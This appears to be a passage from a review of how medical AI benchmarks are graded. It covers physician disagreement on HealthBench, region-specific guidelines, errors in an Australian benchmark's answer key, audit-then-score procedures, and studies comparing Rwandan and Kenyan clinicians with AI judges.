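| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 17 percentage points |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% | |

The last column is the square root of the variance. A typical physician says "met" about 7 points more or less often than average, which means few are especially strict or lenient. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven outliers, but removing those physicians' votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 points.

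They attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to disagreement about particular cases. This overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the case itself. If one reply clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, their labels differ even when the physicians agree about both, and that difference is also part of the 81.8%. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. That is roughly 61% of the total variance, including the 2.4% for strictness. The criterion accounts for another 16%, which leaves about 23% for cases where physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't.

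Most of the variation is disagreement about individual cases, which is hard to predict. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians split. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 medical specialties and found no pair that clearly differed. Given one case that split physicians and one on which they were unanimous, their best model based on features such as length and wording picked out the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

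Some of the disagreement may be chance, since a physician might judge the same reply differently on different days. No physician in the file judged the same case twice, so we can't separate this inconsistency from settled differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it could make up 20% to 40% of the remaining disagreement. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined difficult breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Showing physicians some of the same cases again a few weeks later would give a real estimate.

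### Missing details in the question

Borgohain and Mariathas did find one cause of disagreement that a developer can address. Physicians had separately classified some of the conversations by the source of uncertainty. In some, the user had left out a relevant fact or written something ambiguous. In others, the facts were clear but medicine has no settled answer.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Split cases | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
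|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The probability that physicians disagreed was 28% (odds of 0.39) when information was missing and 13.2% (odds of 0.15) when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how often they disagreed. A likely reason is that physicians can agree that a question is open and that a good reply should make that clear.

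When a parent writes, "My child has a fever. What should I do?", a physician who pictures a three-week-old baby will want the reply to send the family to hospital at once, while one who pictures a healthy seven-year-old may consider that alarmist. The two physicians may still agree completely about what each child needs. The country matters too, since a fever in a region with malaria usually calls for a test that a doctor in Norway would rarely order.

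A developer who wants to test medical knowledge should therefore include the child's age, the country and the available care in the question. To test whether the chatbot asks for missing facts, the developer can leave the question vague, as real users' questions often are, but the criterion should say which facts the reply has to ask for. The test can keep questions that medicine has not settled.

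The evidence for this is good but limited. Physicians split on 19.2% of cases across the three groups, which is exactly the rate for HealthBench's conversations about responding under uncertainty, so the comparison probably covers only one of the test's seven themes. The criteria for conversations with missing information may also have been harder to apply. But a second set of labels shows the same pattern, with physicians splitting on 35.3% of cases where a conversation gave too little context and 25.8% where it gave enough.

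Adding the missing details would not resolve most of the disagreement. The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. They agreed on 72% of the cases where information was missing, and still disagreed on 13% of the cases where none was.

### Where the physicians work

The public data don't seem to show whether physicians from the same country agree more often than physicians from different ones, which would be useful to know. The data identify physicians only by anonymous codes. Borgohain and Mariathas, who describe the file in detail, mention no information about country or health system, and they had to guess even a physician's specialty from the conversations that person had judged. OpenAI presumably knows where its physicians work and could publish a broad region for each code. Naming the country might identify some of them, because there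 are only 262 physicians from 60 countries, or about four per country.

The physician effect of 2.4% measures only how often each physician says "met", so it could be low even if location matters. Suppose a doctor in Boston and a doctor in rural Malawi judge whether 100 replies about feverish children give appropriate advice. Fifty replies recommend hospital blood tests, and fifty recommend a malaria test and treatment the same day. The Boston doctor accepts only the first fifty, and the doctor in Malawi accepts only the second fifty. They disagree about every reply, but each says "met" half the time, so the physician effect is zero and all of their disagreement is counted in the leftover.

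*Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* provides indirect evidence from Japan that location matters. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) translated the conversations into Japanese but kept the English criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 in English. In one conversation, a person newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and the reply suggested fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The AI judge marked it down on a criterion that lists foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The reply also did not say that protein helps people feel full, as the criterion required, so it might have missed the points anyway. The mismatch is clearer in a criterion involving short-term, unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong skin steroid that is available only on prescription in Japan.

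Hisada and colleagues report that over 60% of the criteria need local changes or don't fit Japan at all. That figure is probably too high. A language model classified the criteria, and it apparently gave one label to each conversation's whole list, since the counts add up to 5,000, the number of conversations. A single American hotline number could be enough for a whole list to count as needing changes. No Japanese clinicians checked the labels.

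Zheng and colleagues instead started from scratch, with 141 physicians in China writing and reviewing 2,500 cases based on local practice. Each case took its author about 8 to 16 hours.

### Guidelines instead of opinions

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion risks building in regional biases and the habits of individual doctors, and that it covers neglected tropical diseases thinly. They propose tying each criterion to a particular version of a clinical practice guideline and giving more weight to recommendations with stronger evidence, using GRADE, a standard system for rating how certain medical evidence is. They would also add rules for local exceptions. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the Kenyan team drew on guidelines from Kenya, South Africa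 and the World Health Organization but did not run an evaluation.

Basing criteria on guidelines is attractive because anyone can check a criterion against its source. *GAPS* (2025), a test whose criteria are generated from guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for using criteria with no formal link to medical evidence. But guidelines would not necessarily make physicians agree more. The disagreements in the public file are about whether a reply meets a criterion, and a citation doesn't settle whether "very fine needles" is an adequate answer to a phobia. A guideline would help only if it led to a more specific criterion.

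In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into patient scenarios with grading criteria. For 731 scenarios, they wrote one set of criteria from the US edition and another from the International edition. Seven of Google's Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 points higher on the US versions. Giving the models the right edition cut the gap to 5.4 points, while giving them the wrong one lowered their scores in both regions. The researchers could not have found this gap with a single set of criteria for the whole world. Even so, the International edition draws on American, British, European and other guidelines, and its advice may not suit a clinic in Malawi. It also relies on expert opinion where evidence is scarce.

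Departing from a guideline can also be good care. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave 200 scenarios to nine experienced primary care physicians. Only 50.5% of their plans followed the recommendations, although just 2% contained a major deviation. Some of the shortfall came from real omissions, since more than half the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care. Some probably came from doctors' habit of writing short notes and spreading tests over several visits.

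In their August 2026 paper *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid give an example of what guidelines can miss. An 87-year-old woman with heart disease had swollen feet, a side effect of one of her heart drugs, diltiazem. She was taking furosemide to reduce the swelling, but the drug was worsening her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on guidelines and other medical literature, recommended more furosemide. Guidelines for each condition contain little about a chain of side effects like this one, and they can take years to update.

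Replacing physicians with guidelines might also change less than either side expects. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test based on clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. About 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. They note that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in practice. Physicians asked to write criteria may look up the official answer and leave out their own judgement, which was the reason for asking them.

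### Treatment outcomes instead of opinions

Kaul and Khurshid want evaluations to rely more on what happened to real patients. They argue, in part, that agreement with clinicians is a poor substitute for accuracy. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether a reply was free of factual errors. The two clinicians disagreed with each other in 1,258 cases (25%).

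GPT-4.1 and both clinicians gave the same verdict on 3,380 cases, or 66%. If those verdicts were right and GPT-4.1 was wrong about all the other cases, GPT-4.1 would be 66% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was instead right about all the other cases, it would be 100% accurate and the clinicians 79%. The labels are consistent with both extremes, though neither is likely.

For treatments, Kaul and Khurshid would take the reference answers mainly from completed randomised trials. The developer would give a model descriptions of the patients and treatments, then compare its predicted result with the trial's. Comparing randomised groups averages out much of the luck in any one patient's recovery. Where there is no trial, the developer could use health records that were not in the model's training data.

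Such tests are rare. Kaul and Khurshid went through the treatment studies in a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found only 16 reusable tests of treatment that were based on real outcomes. (Trials of AI tools in clinics, which follow patients after a consultation, are a separate kind of evidence.)

They answer several objections. One is that trials can be too small, lose patients, or exclude the sort of people a doctor normally sees. They reply that these features of a trial's design are known, so a model can account for them when it predicts the result. Another is that a medical AI has to follow guidelines and clinical consensus before anyone will use it. They reply that medical evidence is full of controversy, and that AI should help to resolve it instead of repeating it. They also concede that most medical records aren't ready for large-scale AI training, and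 expect the shift to take years.

Their reply about trial design is less convincing when the patients are in another health system. A trial in American hospitals may show that a drug works when nurses check the patient's blood every week, but not what happens in a clinic without a laboratory. A model that predicts the American result perfectly could still give that clinic bad advice. Somebody who works there has to say which trials apply, or run a new one.

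Outcomes are also a poor test of much of what HealthBench measures, such as whether a reply asks for a missing fact or suits the reader's level of knowledge. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people should still judge qualities such as empathy and ethics. A trial could show whether insulin would help the woman who is afraid of needles, but she is a better judge than her doctor of whether the reply made her less afraid.

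## An Australian doctor writes the answers from national rules

Physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases. They should disagree less when the answer is in a published rule, such as the conditions for a government subsidy on a medicine. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 AI models on Australian rules of this kind. Epstein, a general practitioner (GP) in Melbourne, wrote all 142 questions and their reference answers himself, so the benchmark also shows how much a developer can expect from a single contextual expert.

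### Questions with one right answer

The questions come from national schedules and guidelines and cover five subjects.

| Subject | Questions | What they test | Average accuracy without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare billing | 52 | What a doctor may bill, and in what combination | 64.8% |
| Immunisation and screening | 33 | Ages, intervals and funded groups | 87.6% |
| Subsidised medicines | 24 | Conditions for getting a subsidy | 56.0% |
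| Urgent symptoms | 20 | When to escalate, and first aid | 79.3% |
| Professional obligations | 13 | Rules that bind registered doctors | 77.7% |

In one question, a practice wants to put three genuine, unpaid Google reviews on its website, all praising the care of a named doctor. The model has to correctly answer both whether this is legal and what the maximum fine is for an individual. According to the reference answer, it is illegal because the law bans testimonials in advertising for health services, and the maximum fine is 60,000 Australian dollars.

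For each question, Epstein recorded the source's web address, the date he read it, the sentence that supports the answer and the date the rule took effect. Each model answered twice, first from the question alone and then with the relevant clause added, and could decline to answer. A program marked the answers by exact match, with no AI judge.

Without the rule, accuracy ranged from 51.5% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 92.7% (GPT-6 Astra Pro). Adding it fixed most of the errors. On the testimonials question, 12 models answered correctly without the rule and all 28 did with it. Excluding a few questions that don't suit this comparison, there were 791 cases in which a model got a question wrong at least once. In 684 of them (86%), the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. In 81 it was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right only without the rule.

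Some clauses state the answer outright, such as the one that states the fine. But the share was still 81% on questions where no number or phrase from the answer appeared word for word in the clause. The results are also a best case because a medical product would have to find the right clause itself.

Epstein also tried to trace the 571 wrong answers that ten models gave in July, and could classify 153 of them. Of those, 66% came from superseded Australian rules, 22% came from other countries, and 12% were values that appear in no rule. The other 418 may have a different mix. The 12% could easily be an undercount, because it is hard to show that no rule anywhere contains a particular number.

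Every model can miss a recent change to national recommendations. On a question about an adult vaccine for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, none of the 28 models gave the current recommendation unaided, and 25 gave the previous one.

### Questions the guideline leaves open

On five immunisation questions, the guideline gives no directive, and the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Suppose a handbook recommends a booster after five years for one group of patients but says there isn't enough evidence to recommend an interval for another. A model that answers "five years" for the second group has made up a rule.

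The 28 models gave 140 answers to these questions, and 115 (82%) stated a directive anyway. A model that always declined would do well on such questions, so Epstein paired each one with a settled question on the same topic. The models got both right in only 23 of 140 pairs.

Five questions are too few to compare individual models. Deciding whether a guideline leaves a point open also takes judgement. Epstein first put a sixth immunisation question in this group, then between test runs reclassified it as settled.

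### The rheumatic fever answer

Acute rheumatic fever is a reaction to a streptococcal infection, and repeated episodes can permanently damage the heart. Patients therefore take antibiotics for years to prevent another episode. One of Epstein's questions is how long, at minimum, an Aboriginal teenager should take them after a single episode without heart disease.

He took his reference answer, treatment for 10 years or until age 21, from a 2017 review article. The Australian guideline had shortened the 10 years to 5 in 2020. RHDAustralia's *Clinical Update* explains that an older person is very unlikely to develop rheumatic heart disease if the last episode was at least five years ago and did not affect the heart. Treatment still continues to age 21 if that is later. A patient who falls ill at 14 can therefore stop at 21 instead of 24.

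The models answered in 2026, when the 5-year rule had been in force for about six years. The program marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current answer and eight right for giving the 2017 answer.

The mistake affected other parts of the study. In the second condition, the models received the 2017 text as the governing rule, so Epstein had to discard all 28 of those results. When classifying July's errors, he had also counted six correct answers to this question as uses of a foreign rule.

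Epstein found the error himself while analysing the 20 questions on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, and he published a correction on 23 October. Eighteen of the 19 models now get the point, while the other gave the right number but also declined to answer. The correction moved each model's score by only 0.7 percentage points.

### How two wrong keys would change the verdict

Even a 0.7-point change could alter Epstein's overall verdict. He had decided in advance to base it on the 95% confidence interval around the best model's score. Models fail if the whole interval is below a threshold and pass if it is all above. If the interval includes the threshold, the benchmark needs more questions. He first set the threshold at 90%, then raised it to 95% in September, after seeing results.

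The interval comes from Wilson's formula, where p is the share of correct answers, n is the 137 questions that count towards the score, and z is 1.96:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Best model's correct answers | Score | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 99.3% | 96.0% to 99.9% | Models pass |
| 127 (corrected result) | 92.7% | 87.1% to 96.0% | Undecided |
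| 126 (before the correction) | 92.0% | 86.2% to 95.5% | Undecided |
| 125 | 91.2% | 85.3% to 94.9% | Models fail |

If two of the 127 answers that earned the best model a point matched wrong reference answers, the verdict would change to "models fail". Before the rheumatic fever correction, one would have been enough. For the verdict to change to a pass, nine of the model's ten misses would have to be due to mistakes in the reference answers.

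Epstein has so far found two wrong reference answers among the 142 questions, or 1.4%, without any independent review. He estimates that about 350 questions would settle the verdict if the best model kept scoring 92.7%. But adding questions only reduces the effect of chance. At the same error rate, 350 questions would have about five wrong reference answers.

One person also chose the questions, the answers and the pass mark. Epstein discloses that a "fail" verdict would keep the project going and that the higher pass mark made this verdict easier to reach, which is a good reason for someone else to set the next pass mark.

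### What a source check and a second reviewer can catch

Epstein works under the rules he wrote about, so he is a contextual expert. But rheumatic fever in Australia mostly affects Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, many of them in remote communities in the north. A GP in Melbourne may rarely treat it. On this question he was closer to a generalist than a nurse in a remote clinic would be, even though both work in Australia.

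His dated sources did not prevent the error. A program downloads each source again and checks that the quoted sentence is still there, but a journal article from 2017 will normally pass even after something has replaced it, so the program would also need to search for replacements. Models could do some of this searching. In July, every model scored between 84% and 95% with live web search, even though Epstein had written some questions so that the easiest rule to find online was out of date or from another country.

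It would also help to cite the guideline itself with its edition number, because the year alone is not enough to identify the rule. The version table in RHDAustralia's *The 2020 Australian guideline for prevention, diagnosis and management* (2020) lists a change to treatment length for "selected groups" in September 2020, seven months after the guideline first came out.

Epstein plans to have two other GPs review the keys, and suggests adding a pharmacist and a billing specialist. By the same logic, someone who runs a rheumatic fever programme should check the rheumatic fever question. They would probably find the current rule if they answered the question without seeing the key, using the references they rely on at work. Comparing the key with the quoted sentence would only show that both give 10 years.

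Reviewers from a slightly different field may add little. In a pilot study reported in *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) noticed that second experts often deferred to the first when the topic was a little outside their specialty. This raised agreement without necessarily making the answers more accurate.

### Reopening a key when models disagree with it

When 19 models contradict a key, somebody should check it, because strong models' errors often coincide with suspect labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, found that 42% to 48% of the five best models' errors on one benchmark were on images it had flagged as mislabelled. For about half the images, though, the flags came from AI judges.

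However, disagreement among models is only a reason to check the answer. On one of Epstein's billing questions, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source.

Huang and colleagues, from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, turned this kind of check into a procedure called "audit-then-score". When a model's answer differs from the key, the model has to submit evidence for it. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasoning behind the existing answer and changes the key if the model's evidence is stronger. The model gets a score only after this audit.

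They tried it on long research reports written by AI. Doctoral students checked claims from reports in their own specialties. About a quarter of the claims were known-answer items, and the students knew that there were hidden tests but not which claims they were. Working alone, they were right about 60.8% of the 143 known-answer items. They then audited three successively stronger AI systems, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The first audit went like this:

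| Expert's first answer | Model's answer | Share of known-answer items | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44.8% | All |
| Wrong | Right | 28.0% | 80% |
| Right | Wrong | 16.1% | 83% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | None |

The experts weren't just copying the model, since they usually rejected its wrong answers. Amazon's summary, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, presents the result as evidence that people are more reliable as auditors than as labellers.

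That is probably true of this task, but the figures may exaggerate it. The researchers deliberately falsified 120 of the 143 known-answer items, so an expert who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Some of the improvement could come from experts growing more suspicious. The experts also looked at the same claims four times, and no comparison group rechecked them without a model's help.

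### When deferring to models becomes circular

The last row of the table shows the method's main limit, which is that the audit never corrected a mistake when the expert and the model both made it. If Epstein had written his vaccine answer from the earlier rule, 25 of 28 models would have agreed with him.

A perfect auditor can still make a score less accurate by checking only the questions on which the model and the answer key disagree. Suppose the key has 10 wrong answers out of 100. A model makes the same mistake on 6 of those and gets the other 4 right. It also gets 5 questions wrong where the key is right. Its true accuracy is 89%, but it scores 91% because the 6 shared mistakes are marked correct. The auditor reviews the 9 disagreements and correctly changes 4 answers in the key. The model's score rises to 95%, further from its true accuracy. To avoid this, the auditor should also check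 a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree.

A model that helps revise an answer key also has an advantage over models that don't. Huang and colleagues' own fact-checking system was the challenger in two of the three audits. It then scored 83.4% on the revised benchmark, against 69.1% for the best earlier system, which had not been a challenger. Some of that lead is surely real, since no earlier system beat it on the known-answer items. But the comparison would be fairer on claims that neither system had helped label.

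The risk increases when the auditor is also a model. Huang and colleagues plan to use mostly AI auditors for future updates, and to have experts check again once more than 5% of the answers have changed. They also keep testing the benchmark on items whose answers are already known. These precautions are sensible, but most of those items contain planted errors, which may not resemble the mistakes that two models trained on similar text would share.

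Reopening an answer key is not circular if something other than the model settles the answer, as the current guideline did for rheumatic fever. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) gives another example from a test of medical calculations. An AI auditor checked each original label five times and flagged it if at least four runs found a clinically significant error. The study also produced new labels, and three physicians blindly reworked the 50 cases where the old and new labels differed most. Models helped choose which cases to check, but the physicians' own calculations settled the answers.

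### Answers extracted from documents

Epstein's method is hard to extend to many countries because a person has to read every rule. Two other 2026 benchmarks use models to read the rules instead.

| | Epstein | Bergamaschi and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 142 questions | 731 scenarios, each with two answers | 32,155 recommendations |
| Places | Australia | US and "International" | Nine countries or regions and two international bodies |
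| Who produced the answers | One GP | Gemini models, from a reference work for clinicians | GPT-4o, from 3,418 guidelines |
| Currency of the sources | Checked by an automatic search for the quoted sentence | Editions from September 2026 | Published since 2015 and not marked as archived |

Bergamaschi and colleagues give the example of a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The US edition of BMJ Best Practice recommends a statin for her. The International edition, which follows British guidance here, routinely recommends one only if the risk is at least 10%. A developer with both answers on file can see when a model's wrong answer follows the American rule.

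They also paired older and newer US editions. A man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk gets no drug under the old 10% threshold but gets one under the new 7.5% threshold. If Epstein kept the old answer beside each current one, his program could recognise many outdated answers automatically.

The Gemini models that checked the extracted advice were told to reject anything missing from the source, even if it was medically accurate. This keeps a model's own assumptions out of the answer key, but it also preserves anything outdated in the source, so the method depends on BMJ's editors, who update their advice continuously. Specialist clinicians did not check each scenario, and Gemini models also wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers.

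*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes roughly 3,800 Australian recommendations, about 12% of its total and 27 times the number of questions in Epstein. But it keeps a guideline from 2016 unless the publisher has marked it as archived, so it may contain many outdated answers like Epstein's 10 years.

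Their human checks would not detect an outdated rule that had been copied accurately. Clinicians and medical students compared a sample of the extracted recommendations with the original documents and found very few errors. Clinicians licensed in China also judged whether the simulated conversations made medical sense, but they are contextual experts only on the Chinese guidelines and generalists on the Australian ones.

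Extraction also tends to miss the questions that a guideline leaves open, because Tan and colleagues collect recommendations and the guideline makes none on those questions. BMJ Best Practice, which sometimes relies on expert opinion, may even give a directive where a national guideline gives none. Someone who reads the guideline closely would have to add the open questions by hand, as Epstein did.

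## Rwandan and Kenyan clinicians as graders, compared with AI judges

Most questions that a village health worker asks a doctor have no single answer in a guideline, so somebody has to judge each reply. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, had Rwandan clinicians grade replies from five AI models and from other Rwandan clinicians. The models scored higher than the clinicians who wrote replies, so it is fair to ask whether clinicians should be grading the models. A follow-up tested whether AI judges could do the grading instead. The results are still useful evidence about graders, although newer models have since replaced all the ones in these studies.

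### Questions from 101 health workers

Community health workers provide much of Rwanda's frontline care and have fairly narrow training. Over three weeks, 101 of them in four districts recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about the kinds of patients they typically see. Six nurses listened to all 7,143 recordings and rejected 1,534 that lacked the information a clinician would need. The remaining 5,609 are therefore probably clearer than the questions a real advice line would receive.

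Fourteen general practitioners (GPs) with two to five years' experience and six senior nurses wrote answers, as did Gemini-2, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B. Six more clinicians, from Butaro District Hospital, graded the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and likelihood of harm. Two of the criteria, understanding of the local context and potential for demographic bias, came from consulting people in Rwanda.

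In English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Every model scored higher than the clinicians on average, and Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the GPs. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's output was unusable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, but still higher than the clinicians.

One published example suggests why. A health worker asked how else to help a 52-year-old woman, weighing 38 kilograms, who had become distressed during discussions commemorating the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The clinician replied in a few lines that the woman might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini-2's reply was many times longer and suggested offering her water, guiding her breathing, avoiding questions about the genocide and checking whether she had enough to eat. Rutunda and colleagues say graders seemed to prefer the models'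 fuller answers, which seems reasonable here because the health worker had asked what to do. But neither reply told the health worker where the nearest mental health service was.

Two clinicians graded each answer independently, then met to discuss any scores that differed by more than one point. The researchers dropped 18 of the 524 questions because the clinicians couldn't settle their differences. On the rest, their scores were always within a point of each other, but so would be the scores of two graders who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin, and their kappa would be zero. The clinicians' average kappa after discussion was 0.32, using a version that penalises large differences more heavily. Nobody recorded how far apart their scores had been before they met.

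### Five AI judges score the same answers

Each assessment cost about 9 dollars. Even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over 13 million dollars a year. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) therefore gave five AI judges the same answers, along with the 11 criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to favour long answers.

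A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.20 points of theirs. It was "lenient" if there was a 95% probability that its expected score was more than 0.20 points higher than theirs, and "harsh" if there was the same probability that it was more than 0.20 points lower. Any other result was inconclusive.

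| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Overall tendency | Odds ratio for a higher score on a longer answer | Change in gap from clinicians in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.1-Opus | 4 | Close to clinicians | 2.57 | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient | 1.11 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsh | 1.20 | +0.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1 | Lenient | 3.38 | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient | 1.98 | −0.13 |

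The fourth column shows how much the odds of a higher score rise when an answer is one standard deviation longer. The figure for the clinicians was 1.20. The last column is in points on the five-point scale. Four of the five judges were further from the clinicians in Kinyarwanda, mostly by small amounts, while GPT-OSS was closer. Gemini's change could easily be chance.

A weighted average of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. Williams and colleagues chose the weights to fit these clinicians' scores, so the weighted average might do worse on new answers. A plain average of all five judges matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

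This definition of a match compares average scores, so a judge can pass while getting individual answers wrong. Suppose the clinicians give 50 good answers a 5 and 50 poor ones a 3, and a judge does the reverse. Both average 4, so the judge counts as equivalent. A judge that always scores one point below the clinicians would fail, although adding a point to each of its scores would fix it. In the Rwandan case, the AI judges ranked the answers differently from the clinicians, so their problem was not just harshness or leniency. The average kappa between an AI judge and a clinician was 0.22, and rank agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.24, compared with 0.37 between clinicians.

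### Irrelevant content and demographic bias

The judges did worst on two criteria. Every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient about irrelevant content, which fits with most of them favouring long answers. They were better at noticing when an answer left something out.

No AI judge or jury matched the clinicians on demographic bias. The AI judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians thought some of the roughly 3,000 answers might be biased by factors such as age, gender or ethnicity. Williams and colleagues call this a critical weakness. If the clinicians were right, a developer who relied on AI judges would miss the bias.

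But the clinicians may have read the criterion unusually broadly. A second group of Rwandans could review the answers that lost points to check this, and the results from Kenya give some reason to do so.

### A Kenyan test with more experienced graders

In Kenya, 145 nurses wrote scenarios from their work. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' answers to 507 of these scenarios with those of 51 local doctors. Most of the doctors were junior, and 27 had less than a year's experience. Six family physicians with 10 to 16 years' experience graded the answers without being told who had written them.

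| Criterion | Doctors' average score | Models' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Few omissions of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25 to 4.73 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |
| Attention to local context | 4.33 | Up to 4.86 |
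| Avoidance of demographic and socio-economic bias | 4.86 | 4.91 to 4.94 |

The models led on nine of the 11 criteria. The doctors did comparatively well on local context and on avoiding bias, the only two criteria on which they had a more than 90% chance of scoring 4 or 5.

These physicians saw very little demographic bias in anyone's answers. An AI judge that gave every answer a 5 without reading it would have been within 0.14 points of their averages, so it would probably have matched them by the Rwandan study's definition. An AI judge's success on this criterion can therefore depend on which clinicians it is compared with. This doesn't show that the Rwandan clinicians were wrong, because the models and questions were different.

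The comparison was also uneven. The doctors had instructions to answer as if advising a nurse, while the models had to act as a professor of primary healthcare and use local guidelines. The doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, compared with 377 to 1,015 for the models. A doctor who tells a nurse to refer a child urgently may leave out steps that any nurse knows, and a grader looking for omissions may deduct points for leaving them out. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may partly reflect sensible advice for a clinic with few resources.

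### Writing a good answer and recognising one

The evidence that local clinicians write worse answers than the models comes from grades given by local clinicians. A developer who rejects those clinicians as graders because their answers are worse can't then use their grades to show that the models are better.

Writing an answer and recognising a good one are also different skills. The Kenyan doctors typically spent 10 to 15 minutes on each handwritten answer and had to think of everything themselves. A grader compares six answers and can see from one what another left out. A clinician who would not have thought of a breathing exercise for the distressed woman can still see that it would help.

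That works less well when the grader doesn't know a fact. A grader who would have to look up a drug's dose may miss a wrong one in a long, confident answer. This is a bigger worry in Rwanda, where the graders were GPs with three to five years' experience, about the same as the GPs whose answers they marked. In Kenya, the graders were far more experienced than most of the doctors who answered, so the doctors' low scores are weak evidence about the graders' ability. Giving graders the relevant guideline would help in both countries.

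Knowing local constraints is a third skill, and senior clinicians don't always have it. A hospital doctor may know the best treatment for a feverish child but not whether the village health worker has the drug or is allowed to give it. The health workers and nurses who wrote the questions would often know, but they didn't grade the answers. They could have said whether they could follow the advice and whether they would read 1,015 words of it with a patient waiting. It would make sense for them to grade practicality and for experienced clinicians to grade medical safety.

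The Rwandan graders may have applied some of this practical knowledge. Williams and colleagues report that the clinicians favoured answers written by people, with 2.65 times the odds of a higher score. This preference was stronger than any AI judge's preference for models from its own family. The clinicians still rated the models' answers higher overall, so they were presumably less hard on their colleagues than the AI judges were. That could be loyalty, but they may also have recognised that a short answer was enough.

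### When the graders disagree with each other

Clinicians don't always agree with each other, so it also seems unfair to fault an AI judge just for disagreeing with them. A fairer test is whether the judge agrees with clinicians about as much as they agree among themselves. The AI judges in the Rwandan study fell short of this (a kappa of 0.22, against 0.32 among clinicians), but the gap would probably have been smaller if the clinicians had not discussed their biggest differences before the researchers compared their scores.

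*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) also measured AI judges against how often physicians agreed with each other. On cases from an emergency room, the best AI judge agreed with physicians 91% of the time, compared with 88% between physicians. But on difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the best judge agreed with physicians 87% of the time, compared with 92% between physicians.

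The Rwandan results are less favorable to AI judges than most. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that AI judges often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts, though agreement varied a lot by task. GPT-4.1 also did better as a judge on HealthBench. Williams and colleagues point out that HealthBench has criteria written for each case, but OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians only on the general criteria. The format may matter more, since deciding whether an answer meets a criterion is simpler than choosing a score from 1 to 5.

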